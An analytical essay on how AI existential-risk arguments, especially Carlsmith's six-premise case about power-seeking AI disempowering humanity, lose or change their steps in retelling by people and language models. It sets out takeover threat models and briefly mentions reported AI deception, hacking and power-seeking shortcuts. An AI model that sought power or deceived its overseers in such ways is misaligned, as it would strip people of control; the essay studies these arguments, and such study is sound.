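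Sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with several steps as a way to forecast the future, and some objected that many things would all have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Carlsmith applied the same reasoning by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, though this only brought his estimate down to 5%. One reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of the other side left out the worried group's first argument, which was that survival required many things to go right. Someone who misses that argument will think extra steps can only make catastrophe less likely.

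The researchers had chosen these paid volunteers partly for the quality of their reasoning, so the result is little guide to how common such sceptics are. Published scepticism can be much less explicit. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) reconstructs three common sceptical arguments step by step because academics had rarely examined them rigorously. One of them, the Distraction Argument, is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, which could be true even if all six of Carlsmith's premises were true.

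### What hearing an argument changes

If people lack the steps because they never received them, hearing the argument should change their views. In informal polls by AI Impacts, it made only a small difference. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* reports that about 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. If those percentages represent about 100 people who raised their estimate and 75 who lowered it, a gap at least that large would appear roughly 6% of the time if the arguments had no overall effect.

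One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which said that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, so their ratings are poor evidence that they followed the reasoning. An appeal to expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. According to one commenter, this was because it gave the experts' estimate as about 5%, while participants had started at 24% on average, so people who trusted the experts would have lowered their estimates.

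Concrete cases may persuade people more than experts or long arguments do. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme. The consultancy Engagious (2026) replaced references to the heads of AI companies with an account of a recent incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and its focus groups found the new script much more convincing. Its staff had rewritten the messages between rounds, so the incident may not fully account for the difference. An incident also supports only part of an argument like Carlsmith's, because it can show that AI systems sometimes behave dangerously but not that people would permanently lose control of them.

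A longer event had a larger effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares, whose own estimate for Carlsmith's argument was 77%. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9% after about an hour of talk, objections and questions.

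| Had heard or read about the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Newcomers changed their minds most, as we would expect if the steps were new to them. Before the talk, their estimates were about as high as everyone else's, so knowing more of the argument had not made people more worried. Some newcomers had probably arrived with a conclusion and few reasons for it. But they had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The organisers asked people how much they had heard, but did not ask them to state the argument.

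Field's experts instead read a short passage, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that did not discuss extinction. Their views hardly changed, and no passage had a clearly detectable effect. Some experts had specific objections. One understood a step well enough to reject it, complaining that the passage extrapolated naively from a graph.

### Recall after a delay

No published survey or experiment appears to have tested whether people can recall the steps of an AI risk argument days or weeks after hearing it. The closest test of how long such persuasion lasts is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which reports that 36% to 42% of the change in people's opinions on British political issues remained a month after they discussed an issue with a language model. The study measured opinions, not recall, so the people who stayed persuaded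 may or may not have remembered the model's reasons.

The Harvard event would have suited such a test. A month later, the organisers could have asked the audience to write down Soares's argument and answer an objection Kestin raised, that AI systems trained on human writing may understand human values better than earlier designs would have. They could also have put the same questions to friends who had heard about the talk from audience members. If the audience still knew the steps and their friends didn't, the steps would have been lost in the retelling.

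## How published AI risk arguments have been shortened and replaced

Published texts allow a stricter comparison than surveys, which depend on what people remember and how much they bother to write. A reader can put a later version beside the original and check which steps are still there. Carlsmith's report suits this comparison well because he numbered his premises and gave each a probability.

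### Restatements of Carlsmith's argument

Philosophers who restate the argument have tended to keep its premises and drop the 5% estimate. To criticise the argument, Thorstad (2026) lists all six premises in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, without probabilities, and gives them labels such as "Incentives" for premise 2 and "Alignment Difficulty" for premise 3. He took the list from a later version by Carlsmith, in which premise 4 refers only to power-seeking "in high-impact ways" and no longer mentions a trillion dollars of damage.

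Thorstad also turned each premise into a separate claim, whereas Carlsmith gives each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. By Carlsmith's original figures, power-seeking AI has about a 14% chance of doing enormous damage by 2070 and about a 5% chance of disempowering humanity. Someone who accepts every figure in the report should therefore think that premises 4 and 5, as Thorstad words them, are probably false, and a critic could show this without disagreeing with Carlsmith.

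In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) reduces the argument to three claims: agents with many different goals tend to seek power, developers can't be very confident before release that they have trained this tendency out, and a superhuman agent that values power would be catastrophically dangerous. These cover roughly premises 3 to 6. Tarsney mentions the economic incentives of premise 2 only as background and makes no claim about what will be possible by 2070, so he concludes only that creating such agents would be very risky. To support the second claim, he adds a step, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence does not determine its final goals.

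Both philosophers knew about the missing parts, and both cite Carlsmith, so a reader can look up the rest. Tarsney wanted to examine one premise, and he is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) makes the comparison even easier, with an appendix that sets Carlsmith's premises beside its own reworded claims and a warning that they are not identical. One of these claims is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use, which is not among Carlsmith's six premises.

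An abstract has less room than a full paper to state assumptions. The abstract of *Artificial Intelligence*, by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, introduces two arguments. The first is that, "under certain assumptions", advanced AI systems are likely to seek power dangerously. A reader who sees only that sentence won't know what the assumptions are, but will at least know that there are some.

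Other texts give only the final number. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) has a summary table of estimates that superintelligent AI will cause an existential catastrophe: 18% and 5% from two expert surveys, and 10% this century from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. None of these is Carlsmith's estimate, and the table has no premises. It also omits Ord's assumption, explained in the paper's text, that humanity would put significant effort into reducing the risk. The paper puts the risk without that effort far higher than 10%. Someone who copied Ord's figure from the table might mistake it for the risk without any safety work, and then subtract the benefit of that work a second time.

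| Version | Carlsmith's premises covered | Figure for the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Thorstad's list | All six, each as a separate claim | None |
| Tarsney's outline | Roughly 3 to 6, with the orthogonality thesis added | None |
| Summary table in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* | None | 5%, 10% and 18%, from other sources |

Leaving out parts of an argument also affects which criticisms apply to it. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects that in such narratives the speculative idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, "becomes the given assumption". This criticism fits Carlsmith's report poorly, because the report gives premise 1 a 35% chance of being false. AlgorithmWatch also objects to false precision, which does apply to the report. A retelling without the figures avoids the objection about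 precision, but it is more open to the one about assuming AGI, because "it will become possible to build such systems" then reads as a plain prediction.

Writers can also shorten the support for a single premise. Carlsmith's premise 4 relies partly on instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated this idea in 2012 as an inference that because some aims are useful for a wide range of final goals, many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad points out that many later definitions include the claim that such aims are useful but omit the conclusion that agents will probably pursue them.

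Thorstad doubts the missing inference. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that the argument needs an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Carlsmith covers how far the problem goes in a separate premise, number 5, and assigns it a probability of 40%. A summary such as "AI will seek power, so humanity will lose control" omits that premise.

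### Two statements written to be short

The two best-known short texts on AI risk did not lose their premises in retelling, because their organisers wrote them without any.

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, a call to make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Rethink Priorities used this statement in its survey. The organisers explained in a short preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might help. They also wanted to create common knowledge, so that worried experts would learn how many others were worried and know that the others had learned it too.

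Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, gave another reason in the New York Times article *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. He hoped that a brief text would unite experts who disagreed about the nature of the risks or about what to do. A menu of 30 possible interventions, he said, "dilutes the message".

Leaving out the premises can attract more signatories. Suppose that 80% of potential signatories accept each of Carlsmith's six premises, independently of the others. Only 0.8⁶, or about 26%, would then accept all six and sign a statement that included them. Without the premises, someone who fears engineered pandemics can sign alongside someone who fears a takeover by AI systems. These signatories may never have shared an argument, so it would be a mistake to call the statement a shortened version of one.

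The organisers gave journalists some support for the claim but no step-by-step argument, so a reporter who relied on their press release could explain little about why the signatories were worried. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the Turing Award winners, textbook authors and heads of AI companies who signed. It also cites a poll in which 61% of Americans thought that AI threatened humanity's future, and draws a comparison with early discussions of atomic energy.

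The second text is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025. In 30 words, its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Extinction appears only in the preamble, at the end of a list of concerns that also includes economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and threats to national security. The conclusion has therefore also changed, from the claim that a danger deserves priority to the claim that nobody should build superintelligence yet.

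Readers disagreed about what even these 30 words meant. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) calls the statement a ban, and Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* uses the word "moratorium". But the organisers' press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory, as saying that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Russell read it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

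The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the dispute that followed the statement in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The policy writer Dean Ball objected that any real policy based on the statement would be much less pleasant to sign. The clause about proving safety first bothered him, and he said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had just said never to build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the statement and had imagined that the clause was there to win over people like Ball.

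Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people had rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone defined "child" or "labour". That is a good defence of leaving out policy details, but not much of a defence of leaving out reasons. People could see children working in factories, but nobody can yet observe what superintelligence would do, so readers need some argument about it.

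### A book and its title

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put most of their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument is roughly that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, and that a system trained to behave well may still end up with goals its developers never intended. A system far more capable than people would pursue those goals, use up resources that people need to live, and win any conflict over those resources, and humanity would not get a second attempt. They limit the claim to superintelligence built with anything like today's methods and understanding.

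The title omits that limit, but because it contains the word "if", Yudkowsky and Soares don't have to show that anybody will be able to build superintelligence, or want to. Those are Carlsmith's first two premises, so a fair comparison should leave them out of his calculation too. The other four give 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%, for systems that need not be as capable as superintelligence. The gap to explain is therefore between about 10%, rather than 5%, and near certainty. A listener who shortens the title to "AI will kill everyone" loses the "if" and can't make this comparison.

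Supporters do not always exaggerate. Mowshowitz endorses the book's title, but he introduces it with the milder claim that building superintelligence poses large existential risks. He then explains that "dies" means *probably* everyone on the planet would literally die. He also says people should wait until the risk is far lower, so he allows, as the book does, that better methods could change the answer.

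A summary that is milder than the original can also cause problems. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic raised the charge of a "motte and bailey", making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Duncan Sabien, who shares the book's position, denied any conflict. He added that MIRI's core predictions about misaligned AI were coming true, citing deception, hacking and drives that emerge in training. The claim in the book's title depends on two steps: that training produces unintended goals, and that people could not stop a system with those goals. Sabien's evidence supports the first step but gives much less support to the second.

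### Keeping the conclusion and changing the reasons

Some critics suspect that people who worry about AI kept their conclusion and replaced the argument for it. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) identifies three features of the argument in Bostrom's influential book *Superintelligence* (2014): the danger comes from the alignment problem, AI capabilities will make a sudden jump, and an existential catastrophe is therefore likely. Later arguments dropped some of these. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace kept alignment but not the jump, and argued that human values could stop shaping the future even if progress were gradual. Others proposed risks unrelated to alignment.

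*A shift in arguments for AI risk* explains that Bostrom needed a sudden jump in AI progress to show that a single system could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and that developers could not solve alignment by trial and error. If progress is gradual, developers may notice problems in weak systems and fix them before building strong ones. Some later arguments may still depend on a similar assumption. One commenter on Adamczewski's post observed that an arms race makes sense only if competitors expect sudden progress to reward whoever moves first.

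At a conference in 2019, Richard Ngo noticed how much people's reasons for thinking AI safety important varied. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), he counted at least six serious arguments, any of which a person could believe without believing the others. He had previously thought they were parts of one idea. He admitted that his categories were subjective and overlapped a good deal.

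Carlsmith's six premises are linked, whereas Ngo's six arguments are more like independent reasons. If each of Ngo's arguments established a separate 5% chance of catastrophe, the total chance would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Refuting one would reduce it only to about 23%. People with several independent reasons can therefore reasonably keep their conclusion after losing one.

In the discussion of Ngo's post, one participant offered three explanations for the shift. The original arguments may have attracted newcomers who then rejected them and found others. Some of the original proponents may have changed their minds. Or readers may have misunderstood the proponents, and only the emphasis had changed. The participant thought that either of the first two would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. Another sceptic reasoned that if the old arguments had been sound, the new ones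 should have refined them, not replaced them. But a researcher can find a danger that Bostrom never discussed without showing that Bostrom was wrong.

This history could have come from an honest search for better reasons or from a determination to protect the conclusion. People's later actions help to distinguish the two, because someone protecting a conclusion has little reason to publicise flaws in the old arguments for it or to lower their estimate. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) interviewed a researcher who supported work on AI risk but wanted much better analysis of the arguments that had made it famous. A year later, Carlsmith wrote that he relied less than others on extremely rapid progress, AI systems that keep improving themselves, or one actor dominating the world. He still regarded his report as a version of the "core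 argument" behind much of the concern.

The conclusion also changed. Adamczewski describes *Superintelligence* as concluding that catastrophe was likely, while Carlsmith first estimated the probability at about 5%. Some longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, have since shifted their attention from extinction to outcomes such as an extreme concentration of power.

The recent debate about instrumental convergence also looks more like an attempt to repair the argument than to protect its conclusion. After Thorstad and others questioned the existing proofs, Tarsney set out to make the idea precise. He found some truth in it, but it often couldn't predict what an agent would do. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, so the resulting premise is narrower but better supported.

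These examples make the charitable reading more plausible for particular writers, though Carlsmith's case is hard to classify because he later raised his estimate to over 10% without giving new figures for his premises. A field can also seem to be protecting a conclusion when none of its members is. Suppose an objection convinces 30 of 100 researchers that AI is not dangerous, and they move to other subjects. The other 70 still accept the conclusion for whatever reasons they still have, so an outsider sees a field that lost an argument and kept its conclusion.

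### How many words a message gets

Raymond Arnold, one of the people trying to spread these ideas, argues in *You Get About Five Words* that the more people a message has to coordinate, the shorter it must be. He illustrates this with numbers that he warns at the start are made up. Someone who talks to one colleague for three hours every workday can convey about 4.3 million words in a year. Ten people might read a few books, or about 200,000 words. A thousand people will have one blog post in common, and larger groups get about five words.

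He returned to the question in February 2026 in *You get about.… how many words exactly?*, where he guesses that the limit comes from working memory, the handful of items people can hold in mind at once. When people combine somebody else's idea with one of their own, they have to compress it again. In his example, "ML-based superintelligence would kill everyone" (ML is machine learning) becomes "AI will kill us" or just "AI doom".

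Daniel Filan reviewed the original post and replied that its most memorable part was the number five, which Arnold had hardly justified. Readers had to trust Arnold to accept the number, so the post itself gave them a conclusion with little support. Filan also objected that one item in working memory can be bigger than a word, and Arnold agreed that people therefore get more than five words. Another reader, responding to *You have about Five Words*, thought that at least 1,000 people in effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, had a book's worth of reading in common.

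Arnold's account explains why messages get shorter, but not why the conclusion survives. Five words are enough for a premise. "Dangerous AI will look safe" roughly states Carlsmith's premise 3, and it would help a listener answer more objections than "AI doom" would. But people may not choose a premise. One reader who liked Arnold's idea suggested some takeaways of about this length, and the one about AI was "Default AI destroys all value". Arnold points out that a writer can also use the five words to persuade people to read more.

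Kerry Vaughan's *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* compares the problem to the game of telephone. Vaughan judges a channel by how many ideas it can carry, how deeply people can explore them, whether listeners can give feedback, and whether the setting makes people willing to change their minds. A political quarrel on Twitter fails on all four, while a long personal conversation does well. Vaughan's main example is "earning to give", the idea that some people do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the income. One newspaper headline reduced the philosophical case for it to "Join Wall Street. Save the world.", although that case considers questions such as who would otherwise have taken the job, and one paper on it runs to 15 pages.

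This reasoning made the Centre for Effective Altruism wary of the mass media. *Why we're getting the Fidelity Model wrong* accepts the model but rejects the conclusion that organisations should keep off social media. If the people who know an argument best stay away, others will present it less accurately.

Some groups worried about AI actively promote their views. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an event in Berkeley, California, where people who usually make videos about romance novels, climate change or tech tips got advice on how to spread the message that rogue AI could wipe out humanity. By Vaughan's criteria, a short video is a poor way to explain six linked premises. But viewers have probably already seen films about rebellious machines, so they would know a version of the conclusion even if these groups said nothing.

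### Readers who know the long version

A person who repeats a short text may know much more than it contains. Sabien coined "sazen" for a summary that seems accurate to people who already know an idea but doesn't convey the idea to people who don't. One of his examples is the sheet of notes a student takes into a biochemistry quiz. After half a semester, each phrase reminds the student of something they understand, but the same sheet would have taught them very little on the first day.

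Sabien contrasts a sazen with a blurry photograph, in which a stranger can still make out the face. A newcomer who reads a sazen may picture something completely different and believe they have understood it. One reader replied that many such phrases, like the chess advice to control the centre of the board, are useful reminders and not really traps, although people need practice or teaching before they can apply them.

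The 2023 statement probably works in both ways. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI who signed it, presumably had reasons that the 22 words called to mind. A newspaper reader without that background might think of a robot uprising instead. Comparing texts can't reveal this difference, because both read the same sentence. It also can't show whether a writer who omits premise 2 forgot it, thought it too obvious to mention, or never read Carlsmith. To find out, researchers would have to ask signatories and writers to write down their reasons from memory.

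### Which premise a new result affects

The missing steps matter most when new evidence appears. Russell imagined a superintelligent system whose goal is to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and which gives everyone tumours to speed up its experiments. Thorstad tried this scenario on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that he calls far from the best. He told it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with that one goal, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everybody, it refused and explained that its purpose would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

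Thorstad uses the result against Carlsmith's premise 3. If AI systems understand what people mean, a badly worded goal wouldn't necessarily make them dangerous, and safe systems may not be so much harder to build. Someone who knows the premise can see that the refusal is relevant but weak evidence. Premise 3 compares safe systems with dangerous ones that look attractive enough to deploy, and developers would expect either kind to answer a question about tumours correctly. GPT-4o also only described what it would do. Giving an agent real tools and a task with a harmful shortcut would be more informative. If the agent took the shortcut, that would support premise 3, and also premise 4 if the shortcut involved gaining power. It would reveal little about premise 5, whether people would permanently lose control.

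If a reader of Carlsmith's report lowered the probability of premise 3 from 40% to 35% because of the refusal, the estimate would fall from 5.1% to about 4.5%. Someone who knows only "AI doom" couldn't make that adjustment.

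## How language models shorten arguments they retell

Someone who has no time to read Carlsmith's report can ask a language model to summarise it, which puts another reteller between the author and the reader. The model can have the whole report available as it writes, so whether it leaves out premise 3 depends on the length the user asked for and on what the model selects as important, whereas a person retelling the report a month after reading it might have forgotten the premise. The user can recover the premise by asking again. But if the user sends a friend only the summary, the friend and any model the friend shows it to have nothing else to check.

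Researchers have tested single summaries and chains in which one model's output becomes the next one's input. Newer models have replaced most of the ones tested, so each result applies only to the models named.

### Steps that would have fitted

Legal opinions are a good test because the main purpose of summarizing one is to convey the court's reasons. Elaraby and Litman (2025), in *ARC*, used 1,049 Canadian opinions in which experts had marked the issues, reasons and conclusions. They broke each important argument into small facts and had a language model check whether a summary contained each fact, omitted it or got it wrong. Eight small models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families covered between 54% and 73% of this material on average. The experts' own summaries covered 98%.

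Elaraby, Elhady and Litman (2026), in *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization*, applied the same measure to newer models. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B both scored about 74%, while the experts' summaries scored 98%. The researchers aimed for summaries of about 250 words, close to the experts' average of 270, so lack of space doesn't explain the gap. The experts' score shows that the important material fits in roughly that length, though it is a poor measure of their skill because their summaries probably helped define what counted as important.

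Omissions were more common than mistakes. The smaller Qwen3-8B left out about 30% of the facts and contradicted about 12%. Telling it to list the arguments before writing raised its coverage from 66% to 70%, and training it on summaries by Qwen3-14B raised coverage to 78%. For the small models the researchers trained, about ten example summaries produced most of the improvement, so it is fairly easy to change what a model treats as important.

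A summary can also keep the reasons for a proposal and drop the objections. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) studied summaries that Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku (probably version 4.5, which they used elsewhere in the paper) wrote of two European Parliament debates. They gave each proposal a score from 0 to 1 that starts at 0.5, rises with supporting arguments and falls with opposing ones. A proposal to continue a programme of better regulation scored 0.47 in the debate but 0.89 in Haiku's summary, because the summary kept three supporting points and only one objection. In Sonnet's summary, which kept five supporting points and six objections, the proposal scored 0.54.

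Overall, the summaries preserved which side was ahead for only 19% to 53% of the proposals. These figures overstate the problem, because even a move from 0.47 to 0.54 counts as a failure. The researchers also used Haiku to judge which points supported or opposed a proposal, and it agreed with human coders only 68% of the time. Still, a reader of the Haiku summary would be in much the same position as McGuire's students who had read only reasons for a belief before seeing it attacked.

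### Conclusions that grow broader

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways of broadening a finding: applying it to a whole category instead of a stated number of people, moving it from the past tense to the present, and turning it into a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one such broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts. When the researchers prompted the model to avoid inaccuracies, the number of summaries with broad conclusions rose to 80.

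The odds of a broad conclusion were about 39 times as high in LLaMA 3.3 70B's summaries as in the abstracts, while the odds for Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not differ significantly from those for the abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries of full-length medical articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries that experts had written for a medical journal's digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Some of these changes are harmless, and the researchers did not judge whether the broader claims were true.

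Carlsmith's premise 4 is about some deployed systems. It becomes "advanced AI systems seek power" when it is restated about the whole category, and that claim is much stronger and easier to attack.

Published research may be losing cautious wording too. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less frequent in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use. This is consistent with models removing such words, but researchers' own writing habits could have changed over the same period.

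### What each length has room for

These examples are illustrations, not model output. One sentence could read, "Carlsmith estimates a roughly 5% chance that by 2070 AI systems that seek power will have permanently disempowered humanity," which keeps the figure and the date but none of the reasoning. Another could read, "People will have strong incentives to build powerful AI before they can make it safe, so it could permanently take power from humanity," which keeps the gist of premises 2 and 3 but omits the figure and the date. A longer sentence could hold a little more, but at this length the writer mostly has to choose between the estimate and the reasoning.

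A paragraph has room for the whole structure:

Carlsmith puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. He multiplies the probabilities of six steps, each assuming the earlier ones happen. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and outperform people at important tasks (65%). There are strong incentives to build them (80%). Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive enough to deploy (40%). Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%). The power-seeking grows until humanity permanently loses power (40%). That loss destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

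| Length | What fits | What the reader still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence, about 20 words | The conclusion, with either its figure and date or one or two premises | Most of the argument |
| One paragraph, about 100 words | The conclusion, all six premises and their probabilities | Carlsmith's reasons for each premise |
| One page, about 500 words | All of that, with about 65 more words for each premise | Most of the evidence and most replies to objections |

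A one-page version could include Carlsmith's three reasons for expecting strong incentives, his reply to the off-switch objection, the range of 1% to 40%, and his later revision to above 10%. A reader with only the one-paragraph version could tell which premise a new result affects but would struggle to defend any of the premises.

A paragraph that leaves out premise 3 therefore does so for a reason other than length. The user may have asked only what the report concludes, or the model may have used the space for Carlsmith's background and the public reaction. Asking for "the premises, the probability of each and the conclusion, in 100 words" would avoid both problems.

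### Chains of models

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) used retelling chains to look for the cultural attractors Sperber described in language models' output. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) mainly tested repeated translation. Distortion built up along the chains, but stricter prompts and a lower temperature (which makes a model's output less random) reduced it.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) report the most detailed results in *Lost Before Translation*. They ran chains of 100 steps with Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each step was a fresh copy of the model that saw only the previous message and an instruction to share "the important parts". One starting text was a 195-word news article about a plan to renovate libraries, and the researchers tracked 26 of its details. After 100 steps, the text was about 50 words long and retained an average of 8.8 of those details. Most of the loss happened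 in the first 20 steps.

The city's name always survived, while half the hedges and half the attributed claims were gone after a single step. One of those claims was a councilman's objection that the timeline was unrealistic. He had also warned about the budget and cited an earlier project that ran 40% over, and percentages and quotations disappeared quickly too. So the chains tended to keep the news and lose both his conclusion and his reasons, rather than losing only the reasons. The article contained only two hedges and three attributed claims, so the exact rates could differ in another text.

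At the end of each chain, the researchers asked the model to write a version for a human reader. The model restored almost nothing, unlike the people who repaired incomplete proofs of the Linda puzzle, but the comparison is unfair to the model. Nobody can work out from the rest of an article that a council voted 6–3, so a model that filled in the missing count would have been making it up.

In another of their experiments, the text contained four arguments about allowing apartment buildings in neighbourhoods of single-family homes. The argument that denser housing reduces emissions kept 34% of its key ideas when it was retold alone and 14% when it was retold with the other three. Arguments that people tend to find persuasive lost less when retold with others, and neither side of the debate had an advantage. Such filtering does far more damage to linked premises than to independent reasons.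 Carlsmith's conclusion, for example, needs both the premise that "there are strong incentives to build such systems" and the premise about a trillion dollars of damage, although the first is duller.

The chains also made the texts sound more equally confident. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain, and rated them on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4. If arguments about AI behaved the same way, a cautious report and an alarming book could end up sounding about equally confident. But the scale measures tone, and the chains might keep or drop a stated probability regardless of how the tone changes.

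These results depend on the instruction as well as the model. The instruction to "share the important parts" encourages omissions, and a request to repeat everything accurately would presumably have preserved more. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes telephone games with GPT-3.5 Turbo that vary the instruction for this reason, including a version that doesn't mention accuracy.

Real chains will often mix people and models. Ghafouri and Ferrara had people read either the original texts or the final versions from the chains, with about 200 participants for each kind of content. Readers found the retold versions more credible and more polished but remembered fewer facts from them. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) has people and models handle different stages of writing the same story. No published experiment appears to have passed an argument back and forth between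 people and models, so nobody knows whether a person who asks "why?" partway through would recover the premises.

### Asking for the missing steps

A reader who wonders why anyone would release a dangerous AI system can ask a model and get an answer in seconds, while finding the right passage in Carlsmith's report could take an hour. If the model has the report, the reader can recover premise 3 this way even after forgetting that the premise exists.

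Models have done well at similar tasks when they had the source. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 75 questions about cancer research papers without inventing or distorting anything, though they left some things out. In *ReviewScore* (2025), Ryu, Jang and colleagues tried to extract every premise, stated or unstated, behind criticisms in peer reviews. Simply asking a model for the premises mostly failed, even when it had the reviewed paper. The researchers then used a logic program to check whether the premises guaranteed the conclusion, and had the model check whether the premises matched the reviewer's argument. People rated the results from Claude Sonnet 3.7, after up to ten rounds of correction, 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness.

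A model given only the conclusion has to recall the argument or invent one. Carlsmith's report is public and widely discussed, so a model may have learned it in training. Even then, supplying the text is usually better. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote of 25 well-known books, from memory and from the full text. A language model acting as judge generally preferred the summaries written from the full text, though *Hamlet* and a few other books were exceptions.

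### Whose steps they are

A model can supply convincing steps that the author never had in mind. In *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, Feng and Hunter (2026) gave DeepSeek v3.2 pairs of statements and prompted it to fill in the reasoning between them. In one pair, the first statement was that landfills produce a lot of odour, and the second was that landfills are a bad way to handle rubbish. When prompted for one step, the model generated the claim that odour is a negative environmental impact. When prompted for six, it generated a chain in which odour indicates poor decomposition, which releases harmful gases that pollute the air and damage people's health.

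These are different arguments. A cheap way to remove the smell would defeat the first but not the second, because the gases would still be there. The original author may have meant either, or just that landfills are unpleasant to live near. Feng and Hunter also told the model in advance whether the second statement followed from the first or contradicted it, and the model wrote steps to match. They scored the steps by whether they helped a logic program recover that relation, so the scores don't measure whether the steps match what the author meant.

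Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test in *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*. They reduced 51 research papers to overviews of about 463 words and had AI agents rebuild each paper from its overview, figures, tables, references and, where available, code. Agents using GPT-5.4 averaged 3.0 serious contradictions of the original per paper, and those using Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 10.4. Most of Sonnet's were in the methods and experiments, and only 0.2 per paper were in the abstract, although short abstracts leave less room for errors. In a comparison on 12 papers, overviews about three times as long reduced Sonnet's contradictions from 9.8 to 2.3 per paper.

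Even these counts leave out the most likely kind of substitution, because Miyai and colleagues used a separate, neutral category for reasonable claims that were absent from the original but didn't conflict with it. If a model gave "companies will be careless" as the reason for a dangerous release, that claim would probably fall into the neutral category. But Carlsmith's premise 3 is about how hard it is to build safe systems, so a reader who received the substitute would look for evidence about corporate culture instead of training and testing.

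Logical validity doesn't show that a reconstruction is faithful either. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) applied the earlier peer-review method to arguments on general subjects, this time with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every reconstruction was valid, meaning that its premises guaranteed its conclusion. But a language model judged these reconstructions more faithful than those of an improved method in only 21% of comparisons, excluding ties.

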